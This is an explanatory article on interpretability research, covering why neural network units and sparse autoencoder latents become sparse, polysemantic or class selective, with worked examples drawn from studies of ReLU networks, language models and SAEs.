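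Li and colleagues then tested whether the sparsity came from the labels or the images. They trained an image classifier on ImageNet-21k, a dataset with about 21,000 classes, after replacing every label with a random one. In every layer, fewer than 10% of activations were nonzero. The same was true when they kept the real labels but replaced the images with random pixels.

A third experiment prevented the network from memorizing random labels for its training images, which could have made some units class selective. It used random images with random labels and never repeated a pair, leaving no relation between them to learn. Any class selectivity on new images could only be due to chance. Yet activations still became much sparser than at the start, with roughly 10% to 20% nonzero in the middle layers and fewer in the first four.

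They suggest that the cause lies in the first steps of training. Suppose that unit i has activation aᵢ and a vector of outgoing weights vᵢ, so it adds aᵢvᵢ to the output. If the target is y, the squared error is ½|Σaⱼvⱼ − y|², and its slope with respect to aᵢ is

vᵢ · (Σaⱼvⱼ − y).

At the start of training, the outgoing weights are random, with mean zero, and unrelated to y or to one another. Averaged over these weights, every term in the slope disappears except aᵢ|vᵢ|², which is positive for any active unit. An active unit therefore adds to the error on average, whatever the target is, and gradient descent reduces its activation. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for cross-entropy.

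The proof applies only at the start of training, because the first update makes the outgoing weights depend on the targets. In T5-Base, the share of nonzero activations kept falling for some time after the first update, then levelled off. The study did not measure class selectivity, so the networks trained on real labels may have become selective as well as sparse. The random-label experiments show that they did not need to be selective to become sparse.

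### Two features on one unit

A sparsity penalty can push each feature onto a single unit and still leave two features on the same unit. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this "incidental polysemanticity" because it happens by accident, even when there are enough units for every feature to have its own. An earlier report on the same work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains it with a toy model.

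The model has n features and m hidden units, where m ≥ n. Each training input contains exactly one feature, and the network must reproduce it at the output. Each feature has one weight per hidden unit, and the network uses the same weights to store the feature and read it back. The hidden units are linear, so their activations can be negative, but the outputs pass through a ReLU. The loss is the squared error plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute hidden activations.

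Let s be the sum of the squared weights for one feature, considered on its own. The network reproduces the feature at strength s instead of 1, so the squared error is (1 − s)². Gradient descent on this error pushes a positive weight w up by 4(1 − s)w, while the penalty pushes it down by λ. The weight grows only if it is larger than λ/(4(1 − s)). With λ = 0.1, this threshold is 0.05 when s is 0.5 and 0.25 when s is 0.9. As the larger weights grow, the threshold rises and more of the smaller weights shrink to zero. Eventually only one weight is left, usually the one that happened to be largest at the start.

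With n features and m units, any two features have a 1/m chance of starting with their largest weight on the same unit. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so about n²/(2m) pairs start on the same unit. In about half of these pairs, the two weights have the same sign, so each feature partly activates the other's output. The resulting error drives at least one of the two features off the unit.

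In the other half, the weights have opposite signs, so one feature sets the unit's activation near 1 and the other sets it near −1. When the second feature is present, the first feature's output receives a negative number, which the ReLU turns into zero. The overlap therefore causes no error that would push training to separate the features. The expected number of polysemantic units is therefore about n²/4m. With 100 features and 1,000 units, that is two or three units, even though there are enough units for each feature to have its own. Experiments with the toy model roughly matched the formula.

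The result depends on some unusual choices. A hidden ReLU unit cannot separate two features by sign, because its activation is never negative. One reader of the earlier report also objected that the features never occur together in the training data. If they did, their activations would cancel and the network would lose both features. The reply was that unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but that the case should be tested. In sparse autoencoders, by contrast, *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) derives polysemanticity from features that often occur together.

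Incidental polysemanticity also makes it harder to interpret units that respond to several features. Such a unit may result from superposition or from an accident at the start of training. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the unit's responses alone don't show which.

### One active unit at a time

Even the strictest limit on activity, one active unit at a time, does not guarantee monosemantic units. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained language models under this limit. It made superposition impossible, but individual units still responded to several features.

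They explain why using a model with a single unit that is either on or off. Each input contains one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature calls for a different prediction. If the unit fires only for A, the model predicts A's answer with certainty when the unit is on, but has to divide its prediction equally among the other three answers when it is off. The cross-entropy loss is zero for A and ln 3 for the rest, an average of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the unit fires for both A and B, the model always has two possibilities left, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic unit. If the four features are treated as classes, its selectivity index is 0.5, compared with 1 for the unit that fires only for A.

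Dividing features evenly among units can have a larger advantage when there are many features. Suppose exactly one of ten units is active on each input, and there are 100 equally common features. If each unit responds to ten features, the loss is ln 10, or about 2.3. If nine units respond to one feature each and the tenth responds to the other 91, the loss is 0.91 × ln 91, or about 4.1. The even split has the lower loss and is very sparse, since each unit fires on only 10% of inputs, but knowing which unit fired still leaves ten possible features.

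Squared error does not create the same preference. It averages 0.5 in the four-feature example and 0.9 in the 100-feature example, whether the unit fires for A alone or for both A and B. Because language models train on cross-entropy, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture would not make these models fully monosemantic, and turned instead to sparse autoencoders, which use squared error.

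These calculations show that polysemantic units can lower the loss when there are fewer units than features, but not how strong the effect is in a full-sized language model, where many units are usually active at once.

### Features that cut across classes

Some units respond to a single feature that several classes share, like the dog-snout unit described earlier. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) reports clear examples in OPT, a family of ReLU language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Some units fired only on the first few tokens of a text, whatever the text was about.

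This led them to look for other units whose firing depended on position. They measured how often each unit fired at each of 2,048 positions in Wikipedia articles, mathematics problems and computer code. The units with the strongest positional patterns had the same pattern in all three. With the three kinds of text as classes, a unit that fired equally strongly in each would have a selectivity index of 0. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten such units responded to different ranges of positions and together covered the whole text.

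Other units were what Voita and colleagues called token detectors. One to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of such a unit's activations, and the unit fired at least 95% of the time when those tokens appeared. The largest model had 5,351 token detectors. Most responded to variants of one word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter. One responded to "he", "him" and "himself", which appear in texts on almost any subject. That unit would have low selectivity for topics but very high selectivity if the classes were tokens.

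The token detectors were in the first half of the network, which also contained many dead units. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of units never fired in a sample of over 20 million tokens. Some of these units may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample.

A token detector can also look polysemantic when classes are based on meaning. A unit that fires for both a river bank and a financial bank may be detecting the word "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) tested how much of the apparent polysemanticity in language models comes from shared words, and found that only a small remainder was due to superposition.

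*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) identified the 30% of units in GPT-2 that were most active for each class in several datasets. For positive and negative film reviews, the two sets of units overlapped by more than 60%, compared with about 30% expected by chance. The paper interprets this as a high degree of polysemanticity, but a unit that responds to film vocabulary would also appear in both sets, as would a unit that is strongly active on every input. The overlap shows that many highly active units do not distinguish the two classes, but it does not show what those units respond to.

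Images of many different classes likewise share edges and textures. When Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues trained an image model with an activation penalty and weights of fixed size, all the patterns it learned were edges or textures.

### When pressure towards sparsity helps

Pressure towards sparsity can make units more specific under the right conditions. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) used artificial data with 512 known features. Each feature was present in one input out of 64, so an average input had eight. A fixed random projection compressed the features into 64 numbers, and they trained a network with 1,024 ReLU units to recover the features from those numbers, using squared error as the loss. They called a unit monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response to the features presented one at a time.

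Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss but had very different units. At low learning rates, many units responded to a large share of the features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic unit each, and another five had two. High learning rates can kill units, as in the ResNet-18, but here they led to more specific units.

The monosemantic units had moderately negative biases, while the most polysemantic ones had positive biases. A negative bias probably helps by filtering out interference. With 512 features compressed into 64 numbers, a unit that detects one feature also picks up a weak signal from many others. The bias keeps the unit inactive unless its own feature is present, much as unit 2's bias suppressed its response to less favoured classes in the earlier example.

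Jermyn and colleagues tested this by starting the biases near −1. This left every unit inactive, which would normally have stopped training, so they used weight decay to move the biases slowly towards zero until units began to fire. They turned the decay off for the second half of training. The networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tried, without any increase in loss. Penalizing activations directly worked about as well. Even so, about 64 highly polysemantic units remained in each network.

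Even on artificial data, the method worked only while the average input contained fewer features than the 64 numbers available to represent them. In a second task, where the network had to calculate absolute values, negative starting biases worked only when combined with a high learning rate or weaker weight decay.

Unlike the one-active-unit language models, the toy networks had twice as many units as features, and squared error gave them no general incentive to combine features. Sparsity pressure is therefore most likely to produce specific units when features are rare, units are plentiful and the loss does not reward combining features. Whether those units are also class-selective depends on how unevenly their features are spread across the classes.

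Sparsity can also be useful when it has no known effect on selectivity. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier that kept only the 128 largest of 3,072 activations in each layer. It reached 74.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 74.9% for the ordinary version. When they replaced 80% of the training labels with random ones, the sparser network was more accurate, at 30.8% compared with 25.4%.

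## How units become class selective without becoming sparse

A unit can respond far more to one class than to the others and still be active on most inputs. This can happen because its output never falls to zero, because its preferred class is common, or because it responds to several classes. It can also happen when a unit learns weights specific to one group of inputs but its bias isn't low enough to keep it off for the rest.

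### Activity that never reaches zero

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) describes a unit that detects speech verbs. It belongs to a small language model that Drori trained on simple stories, and about 98% of the model's weights are zero. The unit's highest pre-activations, between 3.5 and 3.9, occur mainly on words such as "whispered", "announced" and "said", and its lowest, between −7.2 and −6.4, occur mostly on "is" and "are". Over all tokens, the pre-activation averages −2.0, with a standard deviation of 1.1.

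To find out where this preference comes from, they removed the unit's incoming weights one at a time and recorded which predictions changed. They analysed the 20 of 86 nonzero weights with the largest effects. Six raise the pre-activation on speech verbs, three lower it on verbs of thinking, such as "believed", and one lowers it on "would" and "could". Seven respond to commas and full stops, and three to narrower patterns. Some of these descriptions, including the one for "would" and "could", did not meet the paper's standard for a reliable explanation. But they suggest that the unit is selective partly because some weights suppress its response to similar words.

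The model uses GELU, which turns a pre-activation of −2.0 into about −0.05 and leaves a pre-activation of 3.5 almost unchanged. Neither result is zero, so the unit is active on every token under the strictest rule. The next table gives the unit's estimated firing rate under other rules, assuming its pre-activations are normally distributed with the reported mean and standard deviation.

| The unit counts as active if its activation is | Share of tokens |
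|---|---|
| anything but exactly zero | nearly 100% |
| more than 0.01 in magnitude | 73% |
| more than 0.1 in magnitude | 29% |
| above 0 | 3.5% |
| above 1 | 0.2% |

The real distribution is strongly skewed, so these figures are rough. But no distribution with this mean and standard deviation can be positive more than 23% of the time. The speech-verb unit is therefore fairly sparse as well as selective when the activity threshold is zero. It is dense only if small negative outputs count as activity.

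Those outputs can also push the selectivity index above 1, its supposed maximum. If the unit averages 3 on speech verbs and −0.05 on everything else, its index is 3.05/2.95, or 1.03. A sigmoid unit with the same pre-activations would not have this problem. Its activation would be 0.97 at a pre-activation of 3.5 and 0.12 at −2.0, giving an index of 0.78. With a threshold of zero it would fire on every token, but with a threshold of 0.5 it would fire on exactly the tokens where the GELU unit's activation is positive.

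An experiment by Lomeli and colleagues suggests that small negative outputs can't safely be treated as zero. They trained a language model whose units handled negative pre-activations at random, outputting SiLU's small negative value 30% of the time and zero otherwise. The model's loss on new text was 2.15 when the units kept doing this, and 2.36 when every negative pre-activation gave zero. The rest of the model had therefore come to depend on those negative values, or at least on their average.

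Most current large language models use gated units, which multiply a weighted sum passed through SiLU or GELU by a plain weighted sum that can be negative. A strong response can therefore be a large negative number, which a threshold of zero would count as inactive. Szatkowski and colleagues avoid this by keeping only the activations largest in magnitude. But whether a unit counts as active then depends partly on how strongly the other units respond to the same input.

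### A common class

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for single units whose activations indicate a property of the text, such as its language. They studied Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using parliamentary proceedings in nine languages. One unit fired almost only on French text. They recorded its activation on every token, so they could rule out narrower explanations, such as that it responded only to French nouns. Setting the unit to zero in the smallest model raised the loss on French text by 8% on average and hardly changed the loss on the other languages. The unit also fired on French names in text that was not in French.

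Every token of a French document counts as French, so a unit that detects the language has to fire almost continuously while the document lasts. As with the medical scans in the earlier example, how often it fires overall depends on the test data. If French makes up a fraction p of the tokens, and the unit fires on a fraction h of French tokens and a fraction g of all others, then

firing rate = p × h + (1 − p) × g.

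The table uses invented values of 95% for h and 1% for g.

| Share of French in the test data | Firing rate | Share of activating tokens that are French |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9% | 49% |
| 11% | 11% | 92% |
| 50% | 48% | 99% |
| 90% | 86% | 99.9% |

The second row matches Gurnee and colleagues' data, in which each language made up about 11% of the examples. If the unit fires with the same strength whenever it is active, its selectivity index for French against everything else is 0.98 in every row, because the index compares class averages. The same unit could therefore be rarely active in one study and active on half of all inputs in another, with identical selectivity.

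Scores that count errors do change with the mix. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, studied a unit that responds to German text in the 70-million-parameter model. They fitted a threshold to separate 10,000 activations on German from 10,000 on English, and the unit reached an F1 score of 0.97 out of 1. F1 combines the share of German tokens above the threshold with the share of tokens above the threshold that are German. If 3% of the tokens in each language fall on the wrong side, the unit exceeds the threshold on half of this balanced set. In text that is 1% German, it would exceed the same threshold on only 4% of tokens, and F1 would drop to 0.39.

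Measuring each language separately avoids this dependence. Tang and colleagues, in *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024), calculate how often a unit's activation exceeds zero in each language, then divide each rate by the sum of the rates to get that language's share, qₖ. The unit's score is the entropy of these shares, −Σ qₖ ln qₖ. A unit that fires in only one language scores 0. With nine languages, a unit that fires equally often in all of them scores ln 9, or 2.20. The invented French unit scores 0.43 if it fires on 1% of tokens in each of the other eight languages.

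This score does not depend on how often the unit fires overall. A unit that fires on 0.95% of French tokens and 0.01% of others also scores 0.43. To exclude units that rarely fire, Tang and colleagues also require a minimum firing rate in the language concerned. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applied the method to programming languages and required a unit to fire on more than 53% of tokens in at least one language for CodeLlama 7B, and more than 55% for Llama 3.1 8B. With minimums this high, the method selects only units that are densely active in the language where they fire most.

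### Units that serve several classes

In *DNNs as Layers of Cooperating Classifiers*, Davel, Theunissen and colleagues (2020) trained ReLU classifiers on handwritten digits and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing in ten classes. They recorded the percentage of each class's images that activated each unit. In the first two hidden layers, most units fired on some images from several classes. Deeper in the network, each unit fired on either nearly all or none of the images in any given class.

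They also used perplexity to measure how many on/off patterns each class produced in each layer. If a fraction f of a class's images produces a given pattern, perplexity is e raised to the power −Σ f ln f, summed over patterns. It is 1 if every image in the class switches on the same units, and about 1,000, the number of test images per class, if every image has its own pattern. Perplexity was close to 1,000 in the first two layers and close to 1 in the late layers of networks that were deep and wide enough, and it fell fairly sharply in between.

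A perplexity of 1 means that all images in a class produce the same on/off pattern. The patterns may still be the same across classes, since a layer of always-on units would also have a perplexity of 1. Davel and colleagues provide evidence that the patterns differ between classes by building classifiers from the on/off states alone, which could not work if every class had the same pattern.

Their explanation begins with the fact that a ReLU unit receives no correction from images that leave it inactive. Training therefore adjusts each unit's weights to suit only the images that activate it. This helps explain why a unit becomes tuned to a particular set of images, but the process doesn't limit that set to one class.

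As calculated earlier, a unit that fires equally strongly on every image of five digits, and on no others, has a selectivity index of 0.38. Its index can be much higher if it fires more strongly on one of those digits. If it averages 5 on one digit, 1 on each of the other four and 0 on the remaining five, its index is 0.84, although it still fires on half of the images.

Davel and colleagues call their deep units "highly selective", which is reasonable because knowing that the five-digit unit fired rules out half the classes. Studies of language units use a similar convention. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) notes that, under the entropy method, a unit shared by several languages counts as specific to those languages if its entropy is low enough.

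But such a unit does not respond much more to one class than to every other, so calling it class selective without qualification is misleading. It is clearer to name the group of classes it is selective for. A unit that fires for sandals, sneakers and ankle boots in Fashion-MNIST has an index of 0.64 and fires on 30% of images. Merging the three labels into "footwear" raises its index to 1 without changing its firing rate. A unit that fires for sandals, bags and coats has the same index and firing rate under the original labels, but its group has no obvious name.

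### Specialized weights and broad activity

A task can also lead units to specialize when the training data have no class labels. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) trained networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 units to predict a number. The inputs came from 25 equally common clusters, each with its own rule for the answer.

In the simplest version, each input was a list of 60 numbers. The first 25 identified the cluster. For cluster 3, for example, the third number was close to 1 and the other 24 were close to 0. The next 25 varied at random, and the answer for each cluster depended on just one of them. The last ten were irrelevant. The network received no cluster labels, so it had to learn both which cluster an input came from and which number determined the answer for that cluster.

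Abedsoltan and colleagues gave each unit a specialization score and a monosemanticity score. The specialization score is calculated from the unit's incoming weights. For each cluster, they took the weights on two input numbers, the one that identifies the cluster and the one that determines its answer, and divided the Euclidean norm of this pair by the norm of all the unit's incoming weights. The unit's score is the highest of these ratios, and they called a unit specialized if it scored at least 0.9. The monosemanticity score is calculated from activations. It is the share of the unit's total squared activation that comes from the cluster its weights match, so a unit that responds equally to all 25 clusters scores 0.04.

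The table covers the units that accounted for 99.9% of total importance, with importance measured by the size of their weights. ReGLU and SwiGLU are gated units that use ReLU and SiLU, respectively.

| Activation function | Specialized units | Average monosemanticity score of specialized units | Specialized units with a score above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16% | 0.65 | 66% |
| GELU | 78% | 0.44 | 46% |
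| ReGLU | 44% | 0.95 | 96% |
| SwiGLU | 58% | 0.67 | 72% |

GELU networks had the largest proportion of specialized units, but the activity of those units was the least specific. Some of the difference may come from GELU's negative outputs, since squaring makes them count as activity. In a version with 50 overlapping cluster directions, 99.5% of specialized units in ReLU networks scored above 0.5, compared with 65% in GELU networks.

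Two invented ReLU units show why weights and activity need separate measures. Both have nonzero weights only on the two numbers that matter for cluster 3, so both have a perfect specialization score of 1. Unit 1 has a weight of 1 on each number and no bias. Unit 2 has a weight of 3 on the number that identifies the cluster, 1 on the other, and a bias of −2. The figures ignore the small noise in the identifying numbers.

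| | Firing rate in cluster 3 | Firing rate in other clusters | Overall firing rate | Selectivity index | Monosemanticity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 84% | 50% | 51% | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Unit 2 | 84% | 2.3% | 5.5% | 0.98 | 0.93 |

The number that determines cluster 3's answer varies just as much in the other 24 clusters, where it doesn't affect the answer. Unit 1 responds to this number in every cluster, while Unit 2's bias keeps the unit off unless the input comes from cluster 3 or the number is unusually large.

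For a simplified ReLU network without biases, Abedsoltan and colleagues also prove that units specialize. If the starting weights are small enough, each unit's weights align early in training with a single cluster, which depends on the unit's random starting direction. The theorem concerns only weights, but specialized units in this network must also be dense. Inputs from any other cluster are symmetric around zero along the unit's weight direction, so a fully aligned unit fires on half of them. With 25 equally common clusters, it fires on 48% to 52% of all inputs.

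A high monosemanticity score does not mean that a unit is sparsely active either, because squaring gives little weight to weak responses. A unit with an activation of 10 on its own cluster and 1 on each of the other 24 scores 0.81, although it is active on every input. The published scores therefore measure how concentrated the units' activity was, but not how often the units fired.

### How much depends on the threshold and the labels

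One could object that these units are dense or selective only because of how researchers measure them. Raising the threshold can make a layer that is never off look sparse, as with layer C in the earlier example. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) counts a unit as active when its activation exceeds a chosen percentile of all activations. At the 90th percentile, a tenth of activations count as active in any network, however its activity is distributed, so this threshold can't show how sparse the network is.

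The same paper points out that the entropy score also depends on which languages a study includes. A unit that fires only in French and Italian, and equally often in both, scores 0 in a test of English, French and German, so it looks specific to French. Adding Italian raises its score to ln 2, or 0.69. A language label may also misdescribe what a unit detects. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) argues that writing systems matter more to these models than grammar does. Greek is the only one of Gurnee and colleagues' nine languages with its own alphabet, so their data could not easily distinguish a unit for the Greek language from a unit for Greek letters.

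Zero is a meaningful activity threshold for a ReLU unit because it determines whether the unit passes anything to the next layer and whether an input can change the unit's incoming weights. By that standard, the specialized units in the theorem are active on about half of all inputs, although the clusters are equally common and fixed before training. Most of the ResNet18 units that Leavitt and Morcos trained were also selective without being sparse, though each unit was an average over a feature map.

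When French is rare in the test data, the French unit's overall firing rate falls, but the unit still fires on most tokens of any French document, so it is not sparse within French text. The rate within French matters more than the overall rate when the question is whether learning one French text will disturb what the network knows about another.

The speech-verb unit is therefore weak evidence that a unit can be selective without being sparse, since it looks sparse if you ignore its small negative outputs. The ReLU results are stronger evidence. The firing rate of the deep units that Davel and colleagues found depends on the network and the test data, but whether those units are selective also depends on how finely the labels divide the inputs.

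Studies could remove much of the ambiguity by reporting a unit's firing rate inside and outside its favoured class, at more than one threshold. Readers could then work out the overall rate for any mix of data. These figures would also help them judge sparse autoencoder latents that are active on a large share of inputs.

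## Sparse autoencoders and the selectivity of their latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the activations of another, already trained network. Let x be the list of activations that one layer produces for one input. The encoder converts x into a longer list, a, with one entry per latent, and the decoder converts a back into an estimate of x:

a = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

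x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The matrices W and the biases b are learned, and f is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. Each latent's column in W_dec is a direction in the original layer's activation space. The estimate x̂ is the sum of the active latents' columns, each multiplied by its latent's activation, plus the bias. Training reduces the squared error |x − x̂|².

An SAE with more latents than entries in x could reduce this error while keeping most latents active, so it needs another rule to limit L0, the average number of latents active on one input. One option is to add a penalty of λ times the sum of the latents' activations. Suppose a feature is present with strength s, and a single latent with activation a represents it using a column of length 1. The loss is then (s − a)² + λa, which is lowest at a = s − λ/2, or at zero if s is below λ/2. A higher λ lowers L0 by setting the activations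 for more weak features to zero, but it also makes the remaining activations too small.

A top-k SAE keeps the k largest pre-activations for each input, applies ReLU to them and sets the rest to zero, so L0 is at most k without a sparsity penalty. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, which lets some inputs use more latents than others. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold and outputs zero below it.

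### What the training objective rewards

None of these rules depends on a concept or a class label. Researchers hope that each latent will stand for one thing, but they have to test this, because units can be polysemantic even when only one is allowed to be active at a time.

Limiting activity can favour a latent that combines two features. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions and always occur together, each with strength 1. Two separate latents incur a penalty of 2λ. One latent whose column points halfway between the two directions can reconstruct both with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. In a top-k SAE, the combined latent also uses one of the k places instead of two.

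The encoder's shape also limits how selective a latent can be, because a ReLU latent fires only on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that a single latent can match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates all the concept's examples from everything else. Several latents together can match a concept better, because each can exclude different inputs.

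Zhang and colleagues also tested 36 SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters. For each letter, they took the tokens that begin with it and found the most narrowly active latent that fired on 70% of them. The tokens that activated this latent closely matched those beginning with the letter in only 5% of the combinations of SAE and letter. Most latents were too broad. The latent for "b", for example, also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". Zhang and colleagues describe these latents as detecting roughly a letter near the start of a token, a coherent pattern but different from the one used for the labels.

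### Latents compared with the original units

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared SAE latents with the units of the language models they came from. They used five labelled datasets, including DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries in 14 classes, and a set of words each labelled with one of four parts of speech.

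They listed the 80 units with the highest average activation for each concept, then divided the number of units on every list by the number on at least one. For parts of speech, this overlap was about 38% in Gemma-2-2B and about 18% in an SAE with 16,384 latents. An SAE with about 65,000 latents had less overlap on every dataset. But a fixed list of 80 is a smaller share of a larger dictionary, so the three overlaps are not strictly comparable.

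A unit can appear on every list and still respond with a different strength to each concept. To capture this, Fereidouni and colleagues measured how far apart a unit's activation distributions are for k concepts:

separability = √[(H(mixture) − average H(concept)) ÷ log₂ k].

Here H is entropy, and the mixture weights each concept's distribution equally. The difference in entropy is the mutual information between activation and concept when the concepts are equally common. The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if the activation always identifies the concept.

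The table gives the average scores for Gemma-2-2B. The firing rates are L0 divided by the number of latents.

| Latents | L0 | Average firing rate | Parts of speech | News topics | Emotions | DBpedia | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original units) | – | – | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| 16,384 | 285 | 1.7% | 0.425 | 0.567 | 0.389 | 0.543 | 0.511 |
| 16,384 | 116 | 0.7% | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
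| about 65,000 | 197 | 0.3% | 0.549 | 0.626 | 0.407 | 0.644 | 0.537 |
| about 65,000 | 93 | 0.1% | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |

The paper mainly compares the original units, a smaller SAE with an L0 of 116 and a larger one with an L0 of 93. On DBpedia, separability rises from 0.405 to 0.621 and then to 0.680. The second increase can't be attributed to size alone, because the larger SAE is also sparser. In the full results, the SAE with the lower L0 at each size scores higher on all five datasets, which is good evidence that separability rises as L0 falls. The effect of size is less clear, because no two SAEs of different sizes have the same L0.

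### How rare latents affect the score

Part of the rise may come from the rule Fereidouni and colleagues use to assign a score of 1 to any latent whose activations all come from one concept. If zeros counted as activations, the formula would yield a separability of only 0.31 for a perfect detector of one DBpedia class, because such a detector carries 0.37 bits out of a possible 3.8.

This rule sensibly gives a perfect detector the top score but, like the selectivity index, it also gives that score to a latent that fires on a single example. If 36% of the smaller SAE's latents scored 1 this way and the rest scored no higher than the original units, the average for DBpedia would still be 0.621. Counting these latents, or comparing the results with those for shuffled labels, would show how much the rule contributes to the average.

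Rarity alone probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. The larger SAE with an L0 of 197 has less than half the average firing rate of the smaller one with an L0 of 116, but it scores lower on three of the five datasets. This is only weak evidence, though, because an average can hide many very rare latents.

A second experiment provides a better check. Fereidouni and colleagues tried to make the model worse at recognizing one concept without affecting the others. Their method reduces each activation according to the estimated probability that it came from the target concept. They measured the accuracy lost on the target concept minus the average loss on the others. On DBpedia this difference was 0.113 with the original units and 0.399 with the larger, sparser SAE. They excluded latents that fired on fewer than 10% of a concept's examples, so very rare latents can't explain the improvement.

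But the sparser SAEs were not generally better at this task. In seven of ten comparisons between SAEs of equal size, the one with the higher L0 had the larger difference in accuracy. The 10% rule may have disadvantaged the sparser SAEs by excluding more of their latents. Even so, the result shows that higher average separability does not guarantee more precise control.

SAEs' advantage over the original units also depended on suppressing activations selectively. With the selective method, SAEs did better in 38 of 40 comparisons. When Fereidouni and colleagues instead switched the most active latents off completely, SAEs did better in only 19 of 40. Many latents that respond strongly to one concept evidently matter for others too.

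### Dense latents with a definite function

A low L0 limits the average firing rate across latents, but individual latents can still fire often. In an SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 116, 100 latents could each fire on 30% of tokens and account for only 30 of the 116 latents active on an average token. Researchers have often suspected that such dense latents are by-products of SAE training, and some have added penalties to remove them.

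Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this suspicion on Gemma 2 2B, the same model that Fereidouni and colleagues used. They call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. They removed the directions of one SAE's dense latents from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had very few dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of other latents did not have this effect, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents. The density therefore seems to come from the language model's own activity.

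Many dense latents came in pairs with nearly opposite directions. An SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative, because a latent's activation is never below zero. If the quantity is positive on half of all tokens and negative on the rest, each latent in the pair can fire on up to half of the tokens.

Some dense latents also had an identifiable function. Near the model's output, 21 of them raised or lowered the probability of next tokens that begin with a particular letter. The latent for "R" fired on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affected most began with R. Another pair of latents tracked the model's uncertainty about the next token. When Sun and colleagues removed this pair's direction, the uncertainty fell, but it fell much less when they held the model's final rescaling step fixed. This suggests the model uses the direction to adjust its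 confidence.

These functions are not the same as class selectivity. The test for letter latents measured which tokens they promote, not which inputs activate them. Other dense latents in early layers respond to a broad class of input, namely nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Whether a token belonged to this class predicted whether such a latent fired, with a score of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance. These words make up much of any text, so a latent that detects them has to fire often, as the French unit does in mostly French data.

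A third group of latents had a clear effect on the model's output but apparently no fixed meaning. One pair separated facts about a casino from its search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues increased the activity of one latent at a time and used a language model to judge which latent's examples the resulting text resembled. For this pair, the result was inconclusive in 4% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 71% when they came from other texts. The latents may track whichever topic is current, though Sun and colleagues could not rule out a general meaning that is hard to put into words.

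The retraining experiment shows that dense activity is present in the language model, but not that each dense latent represents one feature. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some dense latents may be noisy mixtures of sparse features, and others may represent combinations of the model's real dense features. They explained less than half of the dense latents they found, but their results are still a good reason not to discard a latent just because it fires often.

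### Plausible latents from untrained networks

Sparse latents that seem easy to interpret can come from a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained top-k SAEs on Pythia language models of several sizes and on copies with random weights. Every SAE kept 32 latents active per token, so L0 could not differ between trained and random models.

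To judge the latents, Heap and colleagues asked a language model to describe what activated each one. They then showed it passages with certain tokens marked and asked whether the marks fitted the description. The scores for 100 latents per SAE were often similar for trained and random models, especially larger ones. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so that "cat" no longer had a consistent representation. Scores then fell to near chance.

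The control suggests why the random models did so well. In a random network, every occurrence of a token still starts from the same vector. If x is a sum of feature directions, multiplying it by a random matrix gives a sum of new directions with the same strengths, so sparse structure in the input survives. An SAE can then learn a latent that fires on one token, and such a latent is easy to describe.

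Heap and colleagues found evidence for this by measuring how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. In random models, latents usually responded to one token or a few. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract features. The random models' latents were therefore sparse and highly selective for tokens, even though the networks had not learned any features.

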